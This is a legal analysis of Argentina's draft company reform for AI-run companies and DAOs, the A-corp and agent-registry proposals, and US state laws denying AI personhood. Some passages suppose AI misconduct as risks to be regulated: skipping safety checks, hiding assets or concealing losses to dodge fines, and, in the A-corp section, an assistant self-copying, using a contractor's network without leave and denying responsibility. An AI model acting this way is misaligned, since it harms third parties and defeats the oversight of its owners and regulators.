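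Suppose the translation company moved to Buenos Aires, with its founder as sole member and sole administrator. Its AI system could keep choosing clients, setting prices and paying suppliers. To buy an office, the company would need a notarial deed, which a human would sign on its behalf. Unless the company had a supervisory body, the founder would also have to name a substitute administrator, who would be ready to take over if she died. An American company with one member might have nobody ready to do so.

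The ownerless agent Juniper could not use these rules to set up a company for itself, because members and administrators must be persons.

### Decentralised organisations

The bill also creates a company type for decentralised autonomous organisations, or DAOs. A DAO is a group that makes decisions and moves money largely through software on a blockchain, and its members usually hold digital tokens that give them votes. An Argentine DAO could be wholly or partly autonomous. It would own its assets and be liable for its debts, including those its software incurred automatically.

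One or more humans would have to represent the DAO and sign for it in all acts that "require human intervention". The draft doesn't list these acts, but signing a notarial deed for land is presumably one. If anti-money-laundering law required the DAO to register with Argentina's financial intelligence unit, one of the representatives would also have to serve as its compliance officer.

The founding document must name the representative and a promoter, who signs the document and sets up the organisation. The promoter's liability is unlimited, but it covers only obligations incurred in forming and registering the DAO, and it ends on registration. If the promoter hires a lawyer for $3,000 and the registration fails, the promoter owes the $3,000. Someone injured by the DAO's software a year after registration has no claim against the promoter under this rule.

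The DAO's software must ensure that only people who have passed identity checks can acquire tokens, and it must keep each token linked to the identity of the member who holds it. If the software isn't running when the DAO registers, the identity system must be working within six months or the DAO loses its registration. Changing the software to remove the identity checks would dissolve the DAO.

### Why reports about the human role conflict

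The Next Web's *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans* (2026) emphasises the human representative, the promoter and the compliance officer, but iProfesional's *El Gobierno dio marcha atrás con las sociedades automatizadas sin participación humana* (2026) reports that the original bill did not require a responsible human. Each account fits part of the draft. The roles The Next Web describes apply to DAOs, while article 14, on automated companies, mentions no human.

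The general rules on administrators fill most of that gap, but perhaps not all of it. Under Article 2, the law's non-mandatory provisions are defaults that bylaws can replace, and courts must treat a provision as a default if they doubt whether it is mandatory. The law firm Marval's note *Draft Bill to Structurally Reform the General Companies Law* describes the broader aim as letting members set their company's rules freely.

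The argument for doing without a human administrator is strongest for the simplified share company, a flexible type meant for small businesses. The general rules, including articles 88 and 92, apply to it only if its members have not agreed otherwise. Its legal representation "may" be in the hands of one or more humans, whereas the requirement is clearer for a DAO, whose representation "must" be. A founder could therefore argue that her simplified share company's bylaws can leave every decision to software. A court might well disagree, because the company must still publish the names of its administrators.

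Human shareholders would be optional under the bill, because it lets one single-member company own another. The Next Web also writes that shareholders would be optional, but a company would still need some member to meet the draft's definition. The bill's section on relations between companies does not repeat the 1972 law's ban on reciprocal shareholdings, so Bayern's idea of two companies that own each other might become easier to carry out in Argentina.

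A registry would have little opportunity to object, because it would have to register a simplified share company within 24 hours, after checking only formal requirements. It also could not issue rules that restrict what the law allows. Argentina's provinces run most of the registries. In *Resolución Nº 14*, the senate of Corrientes province expressed concern for provincial autonomy and listed the 24-hour rule among the provisions at issue.

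### Milei, Harari and the accountable human

President Javier Milei argues that a legal category for AI-run businesses makes them easier to regulate, because the authorities can act against a named company instead of a program with no legal identity. The historian Yuval Noah Harari objects that removing a clearly accountable human from a company's decisions creates the gap in liability that company law is supposed to prevent. Milei had compared the plan to the Dutch East India Company, and Harari replied, according to The Next Web, that the company burned down the port of Jayakarta in 1619 and then ruled the region as a private empire. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, sided with Harari and wrote that AI agents deserve no more legal standing than a laptop.

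Milei answered Harari on 18 June in Oficina del Presidente's *Legal personhood for AI companies* (2026). If AI-run firms are riskier, he wrote, it matters more that they have identifiable assets for victims to claim, so Harari's fears are "an argument for legal personhood, not the opposite". He argued that AI systems might exploit loopholes, but people do too, and nobody proposed abolishing companies after the Enron fraud. He attributed the Dutch company's abuses to the state, which had given it military and governing powers that an ordinary company lacks.

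Milei is right that a company is better than an agent with nobody legally responsible for it, because creditors can sue the company. But they can collect only what the company owns, since its members generally risk only what they agreed to contribute. The draft lets members choose the amount of capital freely, and article 14 does not require insurance.

Limited liability can also make a dangerous gamble worthwhile for a company. Suppose an automated company has $50,000 and could earn another $10,000 by skipping a safety check, with a 10 per cent chance of causing $1 million in damage. Nine times out of ten it ends up with $60,000, and otherwise it loses everything, so on average it has $54,000. That is $4,000 more than it would have if it ran the check, but skipping the check causes an average of $100,000 in damage to other people.

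Companies run by humans have the same incentive, but their managers can go to prison. Harari pointed out that an AI can't, and also suggested that bankruptcy would be like death to it. Milei replied that these arguments conflict, because an AI system for which bankruptcy is death has more to lose than a human executive and will probably be more careful. His reply holds for a system that values its company's survival and has no better way to protect it than being careful. But such a system might also hide assets or conceal a loss, and one that could move its money to a self-custody wallet might not mind losing the company.

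Milei also expects AI to lower the cost of starting a business, which would produce many small firms instead of a few dominant ones. That may reassure people who worry about concentrated power, but small firms have less money to compensate victims.

The draft partly addresses Harari's objection because an administrator who negligently fails to supervise the AI system can be personally liable. The victim would have to prove fault, however, since article 101 excludes strict liability for administrators. Courts could also hold the company's members or controllers liable if someone used the company to break the law or defeat other people's rights. This wouldn't require proof of intent to defraud, but under the draft courts should use the power sparingly.

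### The change announced in August

Federico Sturzenegger, the deregulation minister behind the bill, defended it before a Senate committee on 24 June. He said there is no reason to think non-human companies would be less safe (Ybarra, 2026, *Sturzenegger fue al Senado y defendió la creación de sociedades no humanas*). The objections concerned liability, state oversight, money laundering and jobs (Muñoz, 2026, *Sturzenegger defendió la reforma que abre la puerta a empresas con IA*). The committee returned to the bill on 11 August (Ybarra, 2026, *Senado*).

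On 19 August Patricia Bullrich, who leads the governing party's senators, announced a change to the bill that would require an automated company to have a natural or legal person responsible for it. She spoke of "physical" responsible persons and of human control, but also proposed that the company's administration include at least one *persona jurídica* (a legal entity such as a company) competent to control automated systems. The exact wording was still undecided.

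On that description, another company could fill the role. Article 92 calls for a company that serves as an administrator to appoint a human. If senators keep that article and make it mandatory, the chain of companies must end with a human. If they leave it as a default, two automated companies might try to act as each other's administrators with no human involved. Article 92 already bars DAOs from serving as administrators, but not automated companies.

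The required human could still supervise poorly. Firms would probably offer to administer automated companies for a fee, and article 92 does not limit how many companies one person can supervise. Someone supervising 300 companies in a 40-hour week would have eight minutes for each. The competence requirement might prevent this, if the final text defines competence and somebody checks that supervisors meet the definition.

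El Día's *Reformar las reformas* (2026) reported on 20 August that the bill was still in committee, and iProfesional expected no vote by the full Senate before the second week of September. No vote appears to have been reported by early December, so the 1972 law presumably remains in force. The new law would take effect 180 days after publication, in June 2027 at the earliest. A separate bill in the lower house, Cámara de Diputados' *Régimen de Modernización Societaria, Jurisdicción Ágil y Responsabilidad Humana (SIMOSO)*, also covers automated companies and DAOs, and its title includes the phrase "human responsibility".

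### Wyoming and the Marshall Islands

Wyoming has allowed DAOs to register as limited liability companies since 2021, and it requires much less information than the Argentine bill would. The founding document of an ordinary Wyoming LLC needs only the company's name and the details of its registered agent, which receives its official mail (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, *How to Count AIs*, 2026). A DAO must also state that it is a DAO and identify the blockchain software that helps run it. The DAO needs at least one member, but the public filing doesn't have to name that member, and the registered agent can be a commercial firm.

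The Marshall Islands' 2022 DAO law, like Wyoming's, registers DAOs as limited liability companies and lets software manage them, but it requires identity information about people with a large share of the voting power. Argentina's draft goes further than both by requiring a named human representative and identity checks on every token holder. Wyoming would better suit an AI agent seeking a company that discloses little about its owners.

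### The A-corp

Arbel and colleagues, two of whom wrote the argument for AI contract rights, propose a company designed for AI management, called an algorithmic corporation, or A-corp. It would own property, make contracts and sue in its own name, but identifiable humans would have to own it.

The proposal starts from the difficulty of telling AI agents apart. In one example, a homeowner lets an AI assistant speed up his internet connection. The assistant makes 17 copies of itself and consults other companies' models. Three months later, the FBI arrives because the home network has been using a defence contractor's connection. By then some of the programs no longer exist, and the others deny responsibility.

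An investigator in this case must find the human for whom each program acted, which Arbel and colleagues call "thin" identity. The investigator must also decide which programs count as a single actor with its own goals, which they call "thick" identity. They argue that thick identity matters because people can't supervise everything their agents do, so the law will need to give AI systems incentives of their own. A fine gives no such incentive to a system that loses nothing when someone pays the fine.

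An action would count as an A-corp's only if it was taken with the company's digital certificate. The human owner would give the certificate to an AI manager, which could let other AI systems use it for limited purposes, such as buying supplies for up to $500. The A-corp would have to disclose its owners, and any sale of it would take effect only once it was on the public record, which would solve the problem of thin identity. In Argentina, by contrast, a simplified share company would record later share transfers in its own books, so the public file could become outdated.

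Thick identity would emerge from financial incentives. AI systems need computing power and other resources for almost any goal, and under the proposal they would hold them through A-corps. A manager would therefore share control only with systems whose goals matched its own, because others might waste or steal the resources. A-corps whose managers chose badly would run out of money and disappear. The survivors would behave like single actors, and they would avoid breaking the law because fines would leave them with less to spend.

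This mechanism works best if AI systems can't easily keep resources elsewhere. An agent with a self-custody wallet and a prepaid server can hold money and computing time outside any A-corp, beyond the reach of a fine on the company. Arbel and colleagues accept that voluntary adoption won't be enough, and discuss making A-corps mandatory. The selection process could also be harmful, since an A-corp with a reckless manager might do a great deal of damage before it went bankrupt.

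### The Autonomy Under Law registry

*Law at the Speed of AI* proposes a registry, called the Autonomy Under Law Architecture, that would record each AI agent as a legal object attached to one or more identified legal persons. Those persons, rather than the agent, would own any property and hold any rights and debts. An agent without such a person could not register.

Each registered agent would carry legal terms, such as a spending limit, in a form that computers can check whenever the agent acts. The terms could also refer to the law in force at the time, so if a new restriction took effect on Tuesday, the system would apply it to a purchase on Wednesday. The paper calls revoking an agent's authority a "legal kill switch".

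Both proposals require someone to be identifiable, so they differ more over who bears the loss than over ownerless agents. If an A-corp ordered the $8,000 storage server and failed to pay the balance, the dealer would have to collect from the A-corp, which might have little money. Its human owner could be responsible for harm she could reasonably have prevented, but would not automatically owe the debt. If the photographer's registered agent placed the order within its authority, the photographer would owe the $6,000 herself.

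If the owner died, an A-corp would keep its property and could continue trading while its ownership passed to her heirs, whereas a registered agent's authority would eventually lapse. The lapse is safer if nobody is watching the agent, but it could interrupt a useful business that the heirs wanted to keep.

The A-corp is stricter than the registry in one respect, because its owners must be human, while the registry requires only a legal person, which can be a company. If Argentina passed its bill, an automated company might register as the person responsible for an AI agent, even if that agent made all the company's decisions. An injured party who used the registry would then find the company, and would have to rely on Argentine law to find a human.

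## US state laws that deny AI legal personhood

Idaho (2022), North Dakota (2023), Utah (2024) and Tennessee (2026) have passed laws under which AI cannot be a legal person. These laws mostly restate existing American law, which already treated AI systems as objects, and they do not affect AI-run companies. A bill in Ohio would go much further, but it has not passed.

### What the four statutes forbid

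Idaho's statute has two sentences, which Blomquist, Long and Gladd reproduce in *Idaho Legislation*. The first provides that AI "shall not be granted personhood" in Idaho, and also covers animals, inanimate objects and "environmental elements". The second preserves the status of any municipality, corporation or other business entity that Idaho law recognised before 1 July 2022. The statute doesn't define AI or personhood, or specify who must obey it. It is in the part of the code on parties to lawsuits, so its most obvious use is to stop an AI system from suing.

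A bakery that registered as a company in 2024 is unaffected by the first sentence, because a bakery company isn't AI. The date in the second sentence doesn't change this. That sentence probably preserves kinds of entity rather than individual ones, and Idaho had recognised ordinary companies long before 2022. A new kind of entity, such as the A-corp that Arbel and colleagues propose, would be easier to challenge. An opponent could call it a grant of personhood to AI under another name, and the second sentence would not protect it.

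North Dakota instead changed the definition of "person" that applies throughout its code. Under the Legislative Assembly's *House Bill No. 1361*, the word covers individuals, organisations and government bodies, but not AI, animals, environmental elements or inanimate objects. The definition only affects how judges and officials read other statutes, so an AI agent cannot claim a right that another North Dakota law gives to "a person".

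The North Dakota Legislative Assembly also considered a broader draft that would have denied AI, corporations and government bodies personhood "or any right personhood entails", with an exception for existing entities. Read literally, that draft might have prevented companies formed after the law took effect from owning property. The final version did not change the personhood of corporations.

Utah's law restricts governmental entities and places no duty on private firms. The Utah Legislature's *Legal personhood restricted* (2024) bars these entities from granting or recognising legal personhood for AI and ten other categories, including weather, plants and astronomical objects. "Governmental entity" means the courts, the Legislature, local legislative bodies and any other state or local body that can make rules or decide cases, according to Counsel Stack's *Utah Code Ann. § 63G-32-101*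 (2026).

The Utah Legislature defines legal personhood as the legal rights and obligations of an individual or of any other kind of person. This definition leaves unclear whether granting a single right counts as granting personhood, which matters for the approach of Leibo and colleagues, who would let lawmakers grant rights one at a time. Suppose a Utah agency let AI agents hold a trading licence in their own names but gave them no other rights. A critic would say that the agency had granted a right that belongs to persons, and the agency could reply that one right is not the whole set. The phrase that North Dakota discarded would have settled the question.

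Tennessee's Senate Bill 837 became Public Chapter 781 on 28 April 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *HB 849*, after the House approved it 93 to 2. AI Law Wiki's *News-Tennessee-AI-Bills-Signed-April-2026* (2026) reports that Governor Bill Lee signed it, though a Tennessee bill can become law without a signature.

Like North Dakota's law, Tennessee's defines "person", and its definition excludes AI, algorithms, software, hardware and machines of any type. The original bill would also have excluded them from "natural person" and "life", but a Senate amendment in April removed those parts, according to LegiList's *SB 837*. The amendment weakened the bill very little, because excluding AI from "person" prevents it from being either a natural person or a juridical person, as a company is. A law that excluded AI only from "natural person" would still allow it to be a juridical person.

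### What changes for an AI agent

The wedding photographer's agent can still order her a storage server in any of the four states. All four have adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which treats the agent as a tool and the photographer as the buyer. A law denying the agent personhood doesn't affect the purchase, because the agent doesn't need to be a legal person to place the order.

The four laws don't affect the translation company either. It is a legal person because somebody registered it, and none of the laws requires a human manager or stops a company from following a program's decisions. Tennessee's sponsors wanted to respond to robots that companies had appointed as chief executives and chatbots that had appeared on ballots, according to the Tennessee House Republican Caucus' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026). Their law only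 defines "person". It confirms that software cannot own a company where the statute requires a "person" as owner, which was already the ordinary reading.

Juniper, the agent with no principal, could not own property, make a contract or sue before these laws, and still cannot, but it has lost the chance that a court would change this on its own. American judges develop much of the law case by case, and a bold Utah judge could once have decided that an AI agent deserved some legal standing, but would now need the Legislature to act first. The Legislature can still grant that standing because a later statute can override an earlier one, so the part of Utah's ban that applies to legislators is closer to a statement of policy.

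The bans leave one remedy against ownerless agents such as Juniper. A court can still seize the agent's coins in an action against the coins themselves, because such an action doesn't treat property as a person.

### Rivers, animals and blame

Much of this legislation began as a response to environmental campaigns. Representative Tammy Nichols, who sponsored Idaho's bill, wanted to stop people from protecting animals or natural resources by giving them the rights of persons, according to East Idaho News' *Bill would bar Idaho's lands and animals from 'personhood'*. She was also concerned about AI, and *Legal Personhood of Potential People* quotes her as saying that "[w]e don't want our children to be inferior to artificial intelligences". In Utah, a national environmental group asked the governor to veto the bill after it passed, KSL reported in *Utah passes new bill to define personhood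 amid environmentalist pushback*.

In November 2024, voters in Everett, Washington, gave the Snohomish River legal rights. Three months later, a state representative introduced a bill to outlaw such grants, using Utah's list of 11 categories that cannot be legal persons, which includes AI. Bills in South Carolina and Missouri copied the list, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit*.

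More recent sponsors emphasise who is to blame when AI causes harm. In SAN's *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight*, Representative Cody Maynard of Oklahoma said that if AI is not a person, "companies can't shift off any accidents onto the AI". Route Fifty's *What's in Ohio's proposal banning AI personhood* (2025) reports that Thad Claggett, who sponsored the Ohio bill, wants courts to hold responsible the human who did wrong, "not some machine that somebody hid behind". In SAN's article, the law professor Michael Froomkin shared that worry but thought a more pressing problem was confusion in some states over whether a chatbot is a product or a service, which have different liability rules.

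The sponsors' fear is reasonable, but no state has offered AI systems the legal status that would make it come true. A firm can already limit its liability more easily through a subsidiary. If a delivery company puts its driverless vans into an uninsured subsidiary with $20,000, and a van causes a $500,000 injury, the victim can normally collect only what the subsidiary has. None of the four laws would help, because the outcome doesn't depend on whether the van's software is a legal person.

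Oklahoma nearly became the fifth state to deny AI legal personhood, through Maynard's House Bill 3546. The Oklahoma House of Representatives' *Maynard AI Safeguards Pass First Committee* (2026) presents the bill as a way to keep people from using AI "to claim legal standing or avoid accountability". The House passed it by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026. LegiList's *HB 3546* (2026) lists its last action on 21 April, when it was awaiting a floor vote. Oklahoma's regular session must end by the last Friday in May, so the bill appears to have died without that vote. It would have taken effect on 1 November and, according to BillTrack50, would have preserved the status of existing companies.

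Denying AI legal personhood has support in both parties. In September 2026 Adrielle Camuel, a Democratic legislator in Kentucky, was preparing a bill to prevent AI from being considered a person or being used to avoid criminal liability, as James (2026) reported in *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*.

### Ohio House Bill 469

Aineko LLC, which ClawBank's agent Manfred supposedly formed, is an Ohio company, so Claggett's bill, the Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469*, would apply to it directly. Under section 1357.04, no AI system could "be designated, appointed, or serve as any officer, director, manager" or hold a similar role in a corporation, partnership or other legal entity. A purported appointment "is void and has no legal effect". If Aineko's operating agreement named Manfred as manager, that clause would be void, but the company would still exist.

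The word "serve" might also cover software that runs a company without holding any title, as in Bayern's method, but the bill sets a consequence only for appointments. If a founder named her brother as manager and let him approve whatever the software proposed, it is unclear what an Ohio court could do under this section.

Section 1357.05 would prevent Ohio from recognising any AI system as an entity "capable of owning, controlling, or holding title to any form of property", with examples including land, financial accounts and digital assets. Under existing law, an AI system already cannot hold a deed or a bank account. The section's next sentence adds a new rule, which attributes everything that an AI system generates or manages to "the person responsible for the AI system's development, deployment, or operation".

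That sentence could change who gets an ownerless agent's money. A court might treat Juniper's $50,000 in cryptocurrency as abandoned under present law, but the bill would give it to whoever deployed Juniper, if that person could be found. Otherwise the claim might pass to a developer who had published the underlying model years earlier and never heard of Juniper.

The same sentence is clumsy when applied to agents that act for a principal. If an investment firm operates an AI system that manages a retiree's $200,000, a literal reading would attribute the retiree's savings to the firm. A court would probably reject that reading, but the problem could arise often because the bill defines AI very broadly. The Consumer Choice Center's *Married to the Wrong Idea* objects that simple trading bots and smart contracts could qualify as AI.

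The bill would also change liability law by making "the owner or user who directed or employed the AI" responsible for any harm the system causes, even if somebody misused it. The provision doesn't mention fault, so a careful user might have to pay for an accident she could not have prevented. Developers would be liable for defects that cause harm, and they might also face the harsher rule for owners, because the bill's definition of "owner" includes anyone who "creates" an AI system. Calling a system "aligned" would not by itself excuse anyone from liability.

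A victim of the driverless van could sue the parent company after showing, for example, that it had deliberately left its subsidiary too little money to pay damages. Allowing such suits comes closer to the sponsors' stated aim than any definition of "person" does. Another section voids any attempt to hold an AI system itself liable, which would rule out the direct sanctions that Leibo and colleagues have in mind. The drafting is unfinished in places. For example, the bill defines "emergent properties" but never uses the term, as Strohacker (2025) points out in *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis*.

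A House committee held three hearings on the bill, the last on 13 November 2025, according to the Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 469*. The Alliance for Secure AI supported the bill, and TechNet, a technology industry group, opposed it. The committee does not appear to have voted since. On 9 November, Trau (2026) reported in *Ohio likely won't pass AI regulations before year ends* that legislators were unlikely to pass AI rules before their December deadline. The bill will lapse at the end of December unless both chambers pass it. Aineko can keep whatever management it has in the meantime.

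### The Utah lawsuit and the missing review clauses

The Nonhuman Rights Project, which asks courts to recognise legal rights for animals such as elephants, sued Utah in January 2025. Its *Complaint for Declaratory Relief* (2025) calls the law "vague and unconstitutional on its face". The challenge rests partly on the separation of powers, because legislators decided in advance a question that judges have traditionally been able to decide. The case was still pending in June 2026, according to The Regulatory Review.

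A victory would help the group's animal clients more than it would help Juniper. Utah judges could then consider whether an AI agent is a person, but they would start from older law, under which an AI agent is not a person.

Tony Rost, who runs an organisation called The Harder Problem, objects in The Regulatory Review that these laws have no sunset clause, which would make them expire unless legislators renewed them, and no procedure for reviewing new science. Rost cites a survey of 582 AI researchers whose median estimate was a 25 to 30 per cent chance that AI systems will have some form of inner experience within a decade. He suggests a ten-year sunset, or a compulsory review if a body such as the National Academies finds that the science has changed.

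This criticism is strongest against Ohio's bill, which would declare AI systems "nonsentient" for all legal purposes. It is weaker against the four enacted laws, because legal personhood has never depended on feelings. The law treats companies as persons because that is useful, even though they have no feelings. A better reason to review the laws would be that AI personhood had become useful too, as Salib and Goldstein expect. Legislators can repeal any of these laws by an ordinary vote, but without a deadline they may never do so.

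Hoel and Aguirre (2026) argue in *The Rights Monster* that AI personhood would be "both unjustified and disastrous". They recommend stronger rules than the enacted laws, including control by natural persons, which those laws don't require of a company.

### Companies and AI systems from other states

A company formed in Wyoming keeps its personhood when it does business in North Dakota. North Dakota's definition of "person", in *Other general definitions*, covers both domestic and "foreign" companies, and in company law "foreign" includes companies from other states. Idaho and Utah deny personhood to AI but not to companies that use it. If somebody challenged a Wyoming LLC because it had no human members, a court in any of these states would normally apply Wyoming law to decide whether the company was valid.

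The result would be different if another state made an AI system itself a legal person, which none has done. Suppose Nevada did and Juniper qualified. Utah courts cannot "recognize" AI personhood, so Juniper could not sue a customer in Salt Lake City in its own name. The case would be harder if Juniper first won $10,000 from the customer in a Nevada court and then tried to collect it in Utah. The US Constitution requires states to honour each other's final judgments much more strictly than each other's statutes, so Utah would probably have to enforce the judgment, although the customer could argue that the Nevada case had no real plaintiff.

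Under the internal affairs doctrine, a court would probably apply Ohio's proposed ban on AI managers only to Ohio companies, although the ban itself is not limited to them. An Ohio company such as Aineko would remain subject to the ban wherever it traded, but a founder who wanted an AI manager could register the company in another state. The liability rules would be harder to avoid, because states generally apply their own law to injuries within their borders. If a Delaware company's delivery robot hit a pedestrian in Columbus, the pedestrian could rely on Ohio's rules whether a person or an AI managed the company.
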